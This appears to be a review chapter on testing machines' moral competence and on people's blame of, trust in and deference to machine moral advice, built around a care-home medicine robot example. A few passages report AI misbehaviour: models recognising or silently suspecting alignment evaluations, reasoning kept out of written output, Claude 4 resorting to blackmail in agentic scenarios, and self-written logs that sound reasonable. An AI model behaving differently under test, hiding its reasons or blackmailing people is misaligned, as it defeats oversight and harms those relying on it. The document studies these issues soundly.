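Evaluators cannot infer moral competence from a model's other abilities. On *MoReBench* (Chiu, 2026), a test that scores reasoning as well as conclusions, performance in mathematics, coding and science did not predict how well a model reasoned about morality. Models also favoured certain ethical theories, including Jeremy Bentham's version of utilitarianism and Kant's ethics.

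### Consistency

A competent judge should give the same answer when only the wording changes. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' responses could change when two options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that earlier findings about the models' moral judgements did not hold up. Haas and colleagues mention another study in which models sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question, depending on whether it was multiple-choice or asked for a short answer in their own words.

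In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave the same dilemmas to people and to several language models. The models preferred inaction to action more strongly than people did. Most of them also tended to answer "no", so their advice could depend on whether the question was about acting or refraining. A model with this bias might say "no" both to a nurse who asks whether to report a refusal and to one who asks whether to keep quiet about it.

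The biases also appeared with everyday dilemmas from an online forum. Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared models with and without the extra training that makes a chatbot, and concluded that this training probably caused the biases. If so, developers introduced them while trying to make the models more useful and better behaved.

Consistency alone proves little, since a robot that ignored every refusal would be perfectly consistent. Evaluators also have to check that a model's judgement changes when something relevant changes. UAB Reporter gives the example of lying to one's spouse, which is usually wrong but usually acceptable when it helps plan a surprise party. Whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. Haas and colleagues want evaluators to swap many such details in and out of each question. This would expose the robot that ignores refusals on Saturdays, but only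 if the day was one of the details varied.

Varying the details doesn't settle which answers are right where cultures disagree. Haas and colleagues regard this as a separate problem and suggest that developing culturally specific tests may take a global initiative.

### Conduct outside the test

Evaluators also need to know whether a machine behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, and this has become harder to establish. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports on the British government's tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

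Even if the model suspected a test, it may have behaved well for other reasons. An honest shopkeeper who recognises an inspector may charge the usual price, but so would Kant's merchant, who is honest because it is profitable. Someone who sees them only during inspections can't tell them apart.

A model may also suspect a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words, and another to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. If the reconstruction is close, the description has probably captured something real. They found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

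Methods like this become more important as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so an evaluator who relies on reading what a model writes will miss more of its reasons.

A record of ordinary use would be more direct evidence, but it can't exist until people let the machine act. For example, there can be no record of how the medicine robot behaves on an unsupervised night round until a care home lets it do one. Some of the evidence for technical functionality therefore depends on a degree of social functionality.

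### The moral Turing test

An older proposal avoids many of these questions by comparing machines with people. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing suggested replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser discussed a moral version in *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent* (2000). The judge talks with both about morality, and the machine passes if the judge does no better than chance at identifying it. This test is attractive because nobody has to settle which ethical theory is correct. Utilitarians and Kantians disagree about many cases, but a judge could recognise either as human.

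Allen, Varner and Zinser saw that such a test would favour machines that talk well about morality, so they also considered a version in which the judge reads descriptions of what a person and a machine did, without details that would reveal which is which. But the judge might then recognise the machine because it behaved better than people do. They therefore had the judge say which of the two acted less morally. The machine passes if the judge does not choose it significantly more often than the person.

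They recognised that even this standard might be too low, because a machine could do some things that are much worse than anything the person did and still match the person overall. A stricter rule could require that the machine never do worse than the person in any single comparison, but it would still be measured against human behaviour, which is far from ideal.

Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz reject the whole approach in *Against the moral Turing test* (2016). They argue that a machine could pass by deceiving the judge, despite inadequate reasoning, or while acting less well than it could. They want verification instead of imitation, and argue that designers should build a transparent, accountable reasoning process that reliably indicates in advance what the machine will do.

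Language models have made the objection to the conversational version much stronger. They first learn to imitate human writing, and later training often rewards answers that people like, so developers are already training them for something close to this test. A conversation also reveals little about conduct. Anthropic's chat-based safety training had been good enough for models that mostly chatted, but it did not stop Claude 4 from resorting to blackmail in scenarios where it could act. A judge who had only talked with the model about blackmail could easily have missed this.

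A defender could reply that any test of a machine's conduct depends on human judgement. Someone has to decide that a refused heart drug calls for a message to the doctor, and human experts write the scoring criteria for moral reasoning. This is a fair point, and it supports the version in which judges compare actions. If nurses read anonymous records of the robot's rounds and a colleague's, and did not find the robot's conduct worse, a care home would have learned something useful.

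How much it learned would depend on the records. An entry such as "declined, no action needed" omits the information a nurse would need to judge the decision, and a machine that writes its own entries may be good at making them sound reasonable. Verification would avoid this weakness, but nobody can yet verify a large language model in the way Arnold and Scheutz want. The method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produces plausible descriptions of what happens inside a model, but these are still far from a transparent reasoning process.

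Even if the records were honest and complete, resemblance to people would not be a measure of good conduct. The robot that ignores refusals on Saturdays learned this from nurses. A judge who compared its weekend rounds with theirs would find them alike and pass the robot, but a resident who refused her heart drug on a Saturday would still be in danger.

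## Treating machines as moral agents: mind, blame and fairness

Suppose the resident who refused her heart drug on a Saturday falls ill, and her daughter learns that the robot knew about the refusal and told nobody. She might ask the care home to repair the robot, as she would a broken lift. Or she might feel that it let her mother down and should have told someone. In that case she is treating it as a moral agent, something that has duties to people and does wrong when it fails to meet them.

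Responses like this are the first part of social functionality. They are separate from the willingness to let a machine make decisions, since most people let a thermostat run the heating without thinking it owes them anything. They do not show whether the robot really is a moral agent. Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2024) review the experiments on how people react to machines in *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, and write that their review has nothing to contribute to that philosophical debate.

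### Agency and experience

Kušić and Nurkić explain such responses through mind perception, the way people judge what sort of mind something has. They draw on the psychologists Kurt Gray, Liane Young and Adam Waytz, who hold that these judgments have two independent dimensions. Agency is the capacity to intend and to act, and experience is the capacity to feel things such as pain and pleasure. People ascribe more responsibility to someone the more agency they see, and are readier to grant rights the more experience they see. Adults have plenty of both, so we blame them for hurting others and also protect them from harm. A newborn baby can feel a great deal but has hardly any agency, so nobody blames it for crying all night.

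On this theory, people see two roles in a moral situation, a moral agent who intends something and a moral patient who suffers from it. They also tend to keep casting the same individual in the same role, which psychologists call moral typecasting. Because machines have aims and tasks, Kušić and Nurkić expect people to keep casting them as agents. They predict that people will therefore hold machines responsible for what they do but deny them the protection owed to moral patients. If the medicine robot fails to report a refusal, people will blame it. If a resident kicks the robot, people may worry about the cost of repairs, but they won't think that she has wronged it.

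The first half of this prediction has some experimental support. According to *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022), people judge a machine more like a human when they see more agency in it, but not when they see more experience in it. The claim that machines will never count as moral patients is harder to defend. If agency and experience are independent, a machine can be busy with tasks and still seem able to feel. Bonnefon and colleagues stress that both dimensions are continuous and that people can place machines at various points along them. Kušić and Nurkić write a few pages earlier that people do not currently perceive AI systems as moral agents, so their prediction is about a future public.

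### Reading moral standing from a broken norm

Kušić and Nurkić suggest finding out how people regard a machine by watching how they react when it breaks a norm. A machine that takes over a social role also takes on the expectations that go with it. Residents expect whoever brings their medicine to be punctual and discreet, for example. When a person fails to meet such an expectation, others get angry, and some will punish the offender even if they lose something by doing so. Kušić and Nurkić hold that people react this way only to someone they regard as responsible and bound by the norm, and argue that if a machine provokes the same reactions, people must regard it as a moral agent.

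The "only" is too strong. People swear at printers and kick vending machines, but few would say that these machines have duties. Anger at a machine is better evidence if it depends on the same considerations as blame between people. Malle and two colleagues set out these considerations in a 2014 theory of blame, and *Perceptions of Violations by Artificial and Human Actors across Moral Foundations* (Maninger and Shank, 2022) applies the theory to machines. Once people think that someone has caused a wrong, they ask whether it was intentional. If it was, a good reason reduces the blame. If it wasn't, blame depends on whether the person had an obligation to prevent it and was able to.

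The daughter could sensibly ask the same things about the robot: whether it held back the information on purpose, whether reporting refusals was part of its job, and whether it could have reached the doctor at the weekend. Some evidence suggests that people do think about machines this way. *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2024) studied blame for incorrect high-risk decisions that involved an AI system. How much people blamed each party depended on whether they thought that party was obliged, and able, to prevent the mistake.

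### The lever

Many of the blame experiments use dilemmas, especially the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it towards one other person. In 2015 Malle, Scheutz and three colleagues compared how people judge a human and a robot deciding whether to kill one person to save four. Participants expected the robot, more than the human, to pull the lever.

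People also blamed a robot more for doing nothing than for pulling the lever, whereas they blamed a human more for pulling it. Malle and Scheutz found this difference again in three further studies in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* The early participants were all in the United States, so Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, ran two experiments to compare them with people in Japan. People in the two countries assigned blame in similar patterns.

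*Innocence over utilitarianism* gives good reason to doubt that people want robots to be utilitarians. In its eight experiments, with 3,752 participants in total, a robot could not do nothing and had to save either one innocent victim of an accident or two people who were to blame for it. Participants judged the robot more favourably when it saved the innocent victim, even though this saved fewer lives, and the same pattern appeared in a web survey of about 19,000 people. People may have disliked the robot at the lever because it did nothing, rather than because it let more people die.

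### The missile

A military dilemma produced a different pattern of blame. *AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, borrows the plot of the film *Eye in the Sky*. A missile strike would kill terrorists about to carry out a suicide bombing, but a child has entered the blast zone. The military and legal commanders have approved the strike and, depending on the version, a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI then launches or cancels it. In the first study, each of 720 participants read one version, said whether the decision was morally wrong, and rated how much blame the agent deserved on a scale from 0 to 100.

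Participants blamed the machines about equally for launching and for cancelling, but they blamed the pilot more for cancelling. With the differences common to all agents subtracted, the pilot received 7.2 points more blame for cancelling than for launching, and the machines received 7.2 points less. The effect was small, but it appeared again in a second study with 549 participants, at 9.6 points.

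People blamed the AI, the drone and the pilot differently, even though they wanted the same conduct from all three. In the second and third studies, participants said what the agent *should* do before learning what it did, and between 80% and 83% supported launching for each agent. This counts against the explanation that people hold humans and machines to different norms.

Malle and colleagues think that people accept different justifications from humans and machines. A pilot who launches the missile is following orders, while one who cancels is going against a decision his superiors approved. Participants may have seen the machines as less firmly part of the chain of command, so the commanders' approval may have had less effect on how much they blamed the machines. To test this, the third study included a pilot who had checked with his commanders and received full authority to decide. An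 ordinary pilot got over 20 points more blame for cancelling than for launching, but for the authorised pilot the gap was only 8.5 points. The narrowing of the gap fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the explanation is plausible but not yet well established.

When asked to explain their judgements, many participants rejected the idea that a machine can be a moral agent, writing that it has no moral compass or is "merely programmed". In the first study, the researchers excluded everyone who gave such answers, which was 29% of those who had read about the AI and 51% of those who had read about the drone. Excluding them makes sense in a study of how people blame a machine once they accept it as a moral agent, but measuring whether people accept it at all requires counting them.

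### Nearly as wrong, much less blame

Maninger and Shank studied smaller offences, using scenarios for the five moral foundations and for a sixth, liberty, which some versions of the theory include. In one scenario a weight-loss kiosk tells a woman how fat she looks in her jeans. In another, a school's robot mascot boos the school's own team. The 281 participants in their second study read about either machines or humans doing these things.

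Participants rated the acts almost equally wrong, at 3.41 out of 5 for machines and 3.56 for humans, but they blamed machines much less, at 2.34 compared with 3.88 for humans. The theory of blame explains much of this gap. Participants saw 82% of the human acts as intentional but only 44% of the machine ones, and they thought machines were much less able to change the outcome. These results do not fit the prediction that people will hold machines fully responsible. People seem to attribute some agency to machines and blame them accordingly.

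*How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans* (Wilson, Stefanik and Shank, 2022) used real-world situations and also found that people perceived the agency of humans and AI differently. People saw humans as highly agentic and intentional. They considered a human either fully responsible or, if they thought the behaviour was a mistake, not morally culpable at all.

People are less likely to see a machine as committing wrongs that depend on a relationship. An employee who walks away while his boss is questioning his work is being insubordinate. When a robot walked away from its user in the same situation, or a smart home system turned up the television while its user was talking, participants often saw no wrong, or a different one. They classified the act as subversion of authority in 21% of the machine cases and 56% of the human ones. This could matter for the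 medicine robot, because much of what a nurse owes a patient comes from their relationship.

Harm may be an exception. In the other five categories, blame rose with the perceived wrongness of an act, but less steeply for machines than for humans. For harm, this difference was not statistically significant. Maninger and Shank take this to mean that a machine loses its partial protection from blame when it hurts someone directly. But they had only 279 ratings of harmful acts, so the result is not strong evidence that there is no difference.

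Intention also helps explain reactions to discrimination and other unfair treatment. *How Humans Judge Machines* reports that people judge humans more harshly than machines for unfairness, mostly because they attribute more intention to humans. Maninger and Shank found results consistent with this. When they controlled for perceived intention, ability and the other components of blame, machines received slightly more blame than humans for unfairness.

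### When several parties could be at fault

People don't extend this leniency to self-driving cars. Bonnefon and colleagues report that, across many experiments, people blame a self-driving car more than a human driver for a comparable crash. But if a semi-autonomous car and its driver both fail to avoid a pedestrian, people typically blame the driver most. Researchers don't know why the pattern reverses, or whether the reversal also occurs outside driving. Answers would be useful because in most workplaces a person supervises the machine, and the two are likely to fail together.

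Other experiments find no special treatment of machines in either direction. In the first two studies of *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025), participants blamed an agent more if it had violated a norm, and this effect did not differ in size between humans and machines. The paper concludes that people hold machines they perceive as autonomous to the same moral standards as humans. As with the missile strike, a lot depends on whether people see the machine as autonomous.

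Armbruster, Mandl and colleagues (2024) asked what best predicts blame and trust. They showed 491 people the decisions of human and artificial agents in four life-or-death dilemmas, and showed 490 people such decisions in four dilemmas with lower stakes. For both kinds of agent, the best predictor was whether participants agreed with the choice and considered it morally appropriate. Participants with a negative view of robots also differed from others in how much they blamed and trusted artificial agents.

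If this is right, a robot can avoid much of the blame by doing what the people around it would have done, even when those people are mistaken, like the nurses who seldom reported refusals on Saturdays.

Participants in these studies blamed humans more than machines on average, but also trusted humans more. Blaming someone usually implies that they could have done better, which can be a reason to rely on them next time. People may therefore blame a machine less because they expect little of it, not because they are satisfied with it. Armbruster and colleagues also found that people generally blamed agents more for acting than for not acting, so the special dislike of robots that do nothing may be limited to certain dilemmas.

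### Splitting money with a robot

Participants lose nothing by giving a robot 60 points of blame, but Kušić and Nurkić turn to economic games, in which a reaction can cost participants money.

In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Suppose the proposer has 1,000 yen and offers 200. A responder who cared only about money would accept, because 200 yen is better than none. But people usually refuse once the proposer tries to keep more than about 70%. In this example, the responder who refuses gives up 200 yen to deprive the proposer of 800, which researchers interpret as punishment for an unfair offer.

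A fair offer in this game could come from a sense of fairness or from fear of a refusal. In the *dictator game*, the recipient has to accept whatever the other player gives, so a player who gives 500 of the 1,000 yen could have kept it all without fear of a refusal.

Someone who refuses a robot's stingy offer in the ultimatum game is treating the robot as an agent that owes people fairness. In the dictator game the robot can't refuse, so giving it half the money treats it more like a moral patient, whose interests count. Kušić and Nurkić see equal treatment in either game as a hopeful sign for the social status of machines. They don't mention that generosity in the dictator game would be evidence against their own prediction that people won't regard machines as moral patients.

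Their main evidence is an experiment that Shoji Nagataki and colleagues published in 2019. According to Kušić and Nurkić, participants offered robots nearly half the money in both games and refused unfair offers from them, even though refusing cost them money. The experiment found no significant difference between how participants treated robots and humans.

### Partners before they were players

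Kušić and Nurkić do not mention that the participants in this experiment performed a coordinated movement task with their human or robot partner before making any moral or financial decisions. Hang, Ono and Yamada mention this important detail in *Influence of perspective taking through robotic virtual agents on prosocial behavior*.

Nagataki, Shibata and colleagues (2017) had described the plan in detail in *Robot As Moral Agent*. The participant and a partner each turn a handle, and the participant tries to keep the two in step by following a red ball. Nobody speaks, and either can change speed or direction at any time. Some participants would do this with another person, face to face or back to back, and others with Pepper, a humanoid robot made by SoftBank. Pepper's movements would follow either a "rich" program that imitated the complicated structure of human movement or a much simpler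 "poor" one.

Nagataki and colleagues included the task because they thought it could lead participants to attribute an inner world to the robot, and with it intention and responsibility. When two partners coordinate, fall out of step and find a new rhythm, each gets a sense that the other has a will of its own. The researchers predicted that people would give almost nothing to the robot with the simple program, which represented robots as we usually know them, and would treat only the robot with the rich program roughly like a human.

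So the researchers did not expect people to be fair to robots in general. If participants treated even the simple robot like a human, this prediction was wrong, and the quality of the coordination mattered less than the researchers had thought. But that result wouldn't show that people treat any robot fairly, because in the plan, everyone who played for money with a robot had first been its partner in the movement task. To find out what that task contributed, researchers would need another group that went straight to the games.

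The planned experiment was also small, with 40 male students at a Japanese university divided among four conditions, or ten per condition. If the published experiment was of a similar size, it could easily have missed a real difference in how people treated robots and humans, so finding no significant difference would not show that they treated them equally. It is reasonable to conclude that some people will share money fairly with a humanoid robot they have just worked with, but this is much narrower than the conclusion Kušić and Nurkić draw.

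### Offers to eighteen robots

Newer experiments are better suited to the general question. *Dictator game decisions with robot recipients* (Dev, de Kleijn and Mukherjee, 2026) reports four studies in which a total of 451 students saw pictures of 18 commercial robots, including humanoids, a robot dog, industrial machines and a surgical system. With no joint task beforehand, the students decided how much of 250 rupees or 10 euros to give to each robot.

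| Version of the game | Participants | Average share given |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary money | 222 in India | 48% |
| Imaginary money | 84 in India and the Netherlands | 48% |
| Real money | 70 in India and the Netherlands | 35% |
| Real money, after a yes-or-no question about giving | 75 in India and the Netherlands | 18% |

With imaginary money, the students were about as generous to a picture of a robot as Nagataki's participants were to their partner. Offers fell to 35% when Dev and colleagues used real money, paying each participant the amount they had chosen to keep in one of their 18 decisions, picked at random. This is still no less than people give to other people in dictator games, which averaged 28% in one large review and 30% in another.

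In the last study, before asking for an amount, the researchers asked, "Would you like to give money to this robot?" Participants said yes in only 39% of cases. The average of 18% includes all the refusals, so when people did give, they gave close to half. Much of the earlier generosity may have come from asking for an amount without first offering an easy way to say no. A person who has to type in an amount may feel that the experimenter expects a gift, and half is the obvious fair amount.

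Dev and colleagues discuss this possibility themselves and point out that robots have no material needs. Their experiment had no human recipients, so comparing their results with the reviews means comparing experiments that differ in many other ways. Their participants were all students, and each tended to give either to all the robots or to none, which suggests that giving depended partly on what a person thought the game was about. The robots still made some difference, because people gave more to the ones they liked. How much people liked a robot predicted their offers better than how human it seemed.

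Hang and colleagues also ran a dictator game, with 128 participants recruited online in Japan. The participants first watched a video in which one robot runs out of power and another shares its battery. Those who saw this through the eyes of the robot that received help then offered a robot more of an imaginary 1,000 yen than those who saw it through the eyes of the robot that gave help. If a short video can change the offers, several minutes of moving together might well do so too. Hang and colleagues add that participants may have been unsure what it means to give money to a robot, or who would benefit.

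This uncertainty also affects the ultimatum game. A participant who turns down 200 yen from a robot may be punishing the robot. Or they may think the 800 yen would go back to the university, and refuse because a fair-minded person doesn't accept an offer like that.

### Belief or habit

Stuart and Kneer (2021) observe in *Guilty Artificial Minds* that philosophers tend to regard blaming a robot as absurd. Yet experiments keep finding that people do it in certain contexts. The two conflict less than they seem to if blame can express a habit rather than a belief that the robot is responsible. People learn to blame by living with other people, and when a machine acts on its own and someone gets hurt, they may react the same way before considering whether it makes sense. Bonnefon and colleagues remark that our anger and punishment mean nothing to machines, but suggest that people react with anger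 and blame anyway, perhaps because machines seem autonomous enough to deserve it.

The effect of wording supports this view. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* describes how people judged stories about robots and humans whose actions had good or bad consequences. At first, participants rated the human as more responsible, and as acting more intentionally, when the consequences were bad. The researchers then removed descriptions of mental states from the stories and clarified the question about responsibility. After these changes, participants attributed more intention and more praise when the consequences were good, for both robots and humans. A settled belief about what robots are should not depend so much on phrasing. The daughter's reaction might likewise depend on whether a nurse tells her that the robot "knew about the refusal" or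 that "the refusal was in the log".

Blame for machines rises and falls with perceived intention, obligation and ability, as blame for people does. A defender of the belief view could reply that a mere habit would not be so sensitive to these factors. But people can respond just as sensitively to something they don't believe in. Readers' pity for Anna Karenina, for example, changes as the plot develops. Someone might similarly follow the usual rules of blame with a robot without believing that the robot is guilty.

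The participants whom Malle and colleagues excluded from the missile study provide some more direct evidence. They had said, in effect, that a machine can't be a moral agent, and most of them accordingly gave it little or no blame. The rest still blamed it to some extent, and they are the clearest cases of habit. A rating of 40 or 50 points could come from habit or from a real belief that the machine is a moral agent, so researchers can't use a blame scale alone to find out how many people hold that belief. They would also have to ask, for example, whether people want an apology from the machine or would accept one.

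Blame has consequences for other people even when it is only a habit. In the third study by Meier and colleagues, the more participants blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other, whether it was a human or a machine. *How Humans Judge Machines* reports that delegating work to AI tends to concentrate responsibility higher up the chain of command, which could work against this effect. If the first effect is stronger in a care home, a daughter who is furious with the robot may blame the managers less for leaving it unsupervised at weekends, even if she agrees that a robot can't be guilty of anything.

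## Letting machines decide and trusting their advice

A daughter may blame the robot for keeping quiet about the heart drug and still want it back on its rounds the next morning, while her neighbour, who has never blamed the robot for anything, may object to a machine deciding what the doctor is told.

Researchers measure people's willingness to hand decisions to machines in several ways. Some ask people whether a machine should be allowed to make a certain decision. Others ask how trustworthy a machine seems as an adviser, or give people its advice and see whether they change their minds. These measures often give conflicting results; for example, people will say they distrust a machine and then do what it recommends.

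### Trust and reliance

Part of the explanation may be that "trust" has more than one meaning. Misselhorn distinguishes trust from reliance, which is counting on something to perform. Trust in a person also involves a mutual relationship. The philosopher Annette Baier illustrated a similar distinction with Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had overslept, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they had only relied on him.

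A resident can rely on the medicine robot in the same way. She expects it at eight o'clock and plans her breakfast around it. If she also trusted it in the fuller sense, she would expect her reliance on it to be part of its reason for coming, as it would be for a good nurse.

When a questionnaire asks how trustworthy a machine is, it can be unclear whether the question is about trust as a full relationship or only about reliance. Someone who has the full relationship in mind may give every machine a low score, however accurate it is, and still use it. A behavioural measure, such as whether people change their answer after hearing advice, shows only that the advice had an effect. People may have changed their answer because they trusted the machine, relied on it or wanted to finish the survey.

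The two measures also cover different things. People rating an adviser's trustworthiness judge the adviser in general, including all the advice it might give in the future, but someone deciding whether to follow one piece of advice can read it and see whether it makes sense.

### Permission to decide

Research on whether people will let machines decide usually starts with a set of experiments from 2018, reported in Bigman and Gray's *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*. Bigman and Gray recruited people in the United States and Canada online, about 240 for most of the studies. Each participant read about either a human or a machine making life-and-death decisions, then rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that it was appropriate for this decider to make such decisions, that this decider should be the one to make them, and that the law or someone else ought to forbid it.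 Bigman and Gray combined the answers into a permissibility score.

| Decision | Outcome in the story | Machine | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | None given | 2.80 | 4.33 |
| Parole for a prisoner | None given | 1.80 | 3.42 |
| Risky surgery on a child | The child dies | 1.91 | 2.81 |
| Drone strike on a suspected terrorist | Four children die | 1.69 | 2.97 |
| The same drone strike | Bad for some participants, good for others | 1.90 | 3.53 |
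| The same surgery | The child recovers | 2.71 | 3.43 |

People usually cite the result for driving, where the gap between human drivers and the computer program is very large by the standards of psychology. But the program's rating of 2.80 is only slightly below the middle of the scale, and much of the gap comes from participants' strong approval of human drivers.

Participants were more hostile to machines in the other stories. In the parole study, the machine was CompNet, a supercomputer that government agencies use for calculations and decisions. The human alternative was a committee of legal and mental health experts and community representatives. Participants also read that parole decisions involve the prisoner's remorse and victims' emotional testimony, which probably made them less willing to let a computer decide.

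People might object to machines simply because they expect them to decide badly. To test this, Bigman and Gray told participants in the remaining studies how the decision turned out. In the surgery story, a car has hit a boy, who will probably be paralysed. An operation could repair his spinal cord but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either a doctor or a computer system decides to operate. When the boy died, participants thought it less permissible for the computer to have made the decision than for the doctor, even though the choice and result were the same.

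The difference remained even when the outcome was good. In the second drone study, which had 485 participants, some read that the strike killed the terrorist and caused only minor injuries to a few civilians. They rated both the computer and the colonel higher, but the gap between the two did not change significantly. Since even minor injuries might count against a decision, Bigman and Gray returned to the surgery scenario, this time with an outcome in which Jason regained control of his body. HealthComp still scored lower than the doctor.

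HealthComp scored 2.71 when it saved the boy, slightly below the 2.81 that Dr Jones received when the boy died. This suggests that a machine may gain little from being right, though the comparison is rough because these were separate studies and the earlier story had praised the doctor's compassion.

### Do people object to the missing mind?

Bigman and Gray attribute this to a belief that moral decisions require a full human mind, one that can both think and feel. To test this, they asked participants in studies 2 to 6 to rate the decider's capacity to think (agency) and to feel (experience). Participants credited the machines with some agency but almost no experience. In the parole study, the machine, CompNet, scored 2.73 for agency and 1.20 for experience, compared with 3.88 and 3.70 for the committee.

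A mediation analysis then estimated how much of the gap in permissibility goes together with the gap in perceived mind. In the parole study, the share was about three-fifths. In the surgery studies and the first drone study, the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant after accounting for perceived mind.

Agency, the perceived ability to think, contributed in all of these studies. Experience, the perceived ability to feel, contributed in most, but not when the surgery succeeded. This complicates the view of Kušić and Nurkić, who emphasise that machines seem cold and unable to feel guilt or compassion, because people also seem to doubt that machines can think well enough. Better machines might reduce that doubt.

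The analysis can't establish that perceived mind causes the objection. People may be less willing to attribute a mind to a decider whose decision they dislike. The second drone study offers some evidence of this. Participants attributed more mind to the decider after a successful strike (2.89) than after a failed one (2.56), even though the outcome has no bearing on whether a computer or a colonel can feel pain. In one of Bigman and Gray's later studies, participants also did not find it significantly more permissible for a machine to make the decision when it claimed to have emotions.

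The experiments also don't show whether people object specifically to machines making moral decisions. Bigman and Gray studied only life-and-death dilemmas and acknowledge that people may object to machines making decisions in many other areas. To find out, they would have needed to compare these dilemmas with decisions that are difficult but not moral, such as which of two bridge designs is cheaper to maintain.

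All six studies were about machines that decide alone. When Bigman and Gray also offered the option of having the doctor decide after hearing the machine's recommendation, most people chose it. Much of the research since then has been about moral advice from machines, which is also how most people now encounter machine moral judgments.

### The same advice from a human and a machine

Myers and Everett (2025) ran four studies with 2,604 participants in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*. In the first, 1,008 people in the United Kingdom read dilemmas about killing one person to save several. In one dilemma, people hiding from enemy soldiers in a cellar can avoid being found only by smothering a crying baby. In another, someone can redirect poisonous gas from a hospital room with six patients into a room with one soldier.

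Participants said what they thought should happen and then read an adviser's recommendation. The adviser either appealed to the greater good or said that killing is wrong even when it has good consequences. Half the participants believed the adviser was a human expert and half believed it was an AI, but the recommendations and the principles behind them were the same.

Participants trusted the AI less, including on other issues, and would have blamed someone more for following its advice. The added blame could matter a good deal at work. A nurse who follows a robot's wrong recommendation may face more criticism than one who follows a colleague's, so she has a reason to ignore the robot even if she believes it is right.

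Even people who agreed with an AI's advice expected to agree with it less often in future than with a human adviser. Myers and Everett think people tend to regard good advice from an AI as a fluke. If so, a machine would need a long record of good advice to earn the trust that a human expert gets from a few good answers.

Participants also distrusted advisers of both kinds for being utilitarian. In dilemmas like that of the crying baby, where the death is the means of saving the others, they trusted the utilitarian adviser less than the one who refused to kill. When the death was only a side effect, as with the gas, they trusted the utilitarian more, but mainly because most of them agreed with the recommendation. When Myers and Everett controlled for agreement, participants trusted the utilitarian adviser less in both types of dilemma.

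The second study, with 1,030 people, added dilemmas in which nobody dies. For example, an engineer must choose between spending a week building houses for people in need and spending it with her lonely mother, who is housebound after an operation. Again, participants trusted human advisers more than AI, and non-utilitarian advisers more than utilitarian ones. In the dilemmas without deaths, however, the distrust of utilitarians disappeared once Myers and Everett controlled for whether participants agreed with the advice. People evidently thought that the engineer should be with her mother, and had less trust in advisers who disagreed.

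People expected the AI to be utilitarian, much as participants in Malle's experiments had expected a robot to pull the lever. Perhaps for this reason, human advisers lost more trust than the AI did when they advised killing someone for the greater good. Myers and Everett suggest that artificial advisers could therefore be useful for raising options that people avoid mentioning for fear of looking bad. A nurse might hesitate to suggest moving the night carer from one frightened resident to three sick ones, whereas a robot would have less of a reputation to lose by suggesting it.

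All these participants lived in the United Kingdom. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) extends the research to 6,896 people in 12 countries. They too generally trusted human advisers more than AI, particularly when the advice was utilitarian. Yet they tended to shift their own judgements toward the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological.

### Following an adviser one doesn't trust

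Landes, Francis and Everett (*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, 2026) looked more closely at this combination of low trust and real influence, using everyday conflicts between selfishness and consideration for others. In one, a man has promised to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200, then finds he could get $300 for it online.

In their first study, Landes and colleagues had 189 people read six such dilemmas with advice that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written. Some participants always received selfish advice ("your uncle will likely understand your decision as a smart financial move") and others always received altruistic advice. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to Frederick Shields, an invented philosopher with a PhD. They then asked participants what the person in the story should do, on a 100-point scale.

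Answers were about 13 points more selfish after selfish advice than after altruistic advice, and the supposed source of the advice made no significant difference. Participants still rated Shields as more reliable than ChatGPT (57.6 versus 51.1 out of 100), and as more trustworthy when the advice was altruistic. They did not rate his advice any higher, so they seem to have doubted ChatGPT as an adviser without finding fault with its advice.

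Landes and colleagues conclude that the two advisers were "equally persuasive", but their study was too small to establish this. Its margin of error allowed for a difference between ChatGPT and Shields nearly as large as the effect of the advice. However, Wolff also reports in a 2026 dissertation that AI and human advice had comparable influence in nine dilemmas about sacrificing lives. Deontological advice reliably changed people's choices in those dilemmas while utilitarian advice had little effect, which fits the results from the 12 countries.

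The second study tested whether a record of bad advice would make a machine less persuasive. Its 490 participants first answered a dilemma and then asked a chatbot called AdviceAI for help with problems of their own choosing. Landes and colleagues had secretly instructed the chatbot to give some of them useless advice. When one participant asked what to do about teammates who weren't doing their share of a group project, it recommended daily interpretive dance sessions and at least three varieties of potted plants.

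Participants thought this version was terrible. AdviceAI then gave everyone sensible-looking advice about the original dilemma, and they answered it again. Selfish and altruistic advice moved answers about 24 points apart among people who had used the good chatbot and about 29 points apart among those who had used the absurd one, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The machine's earlier failures had lowered its trustworthiness ratings without making its next advice less effective.

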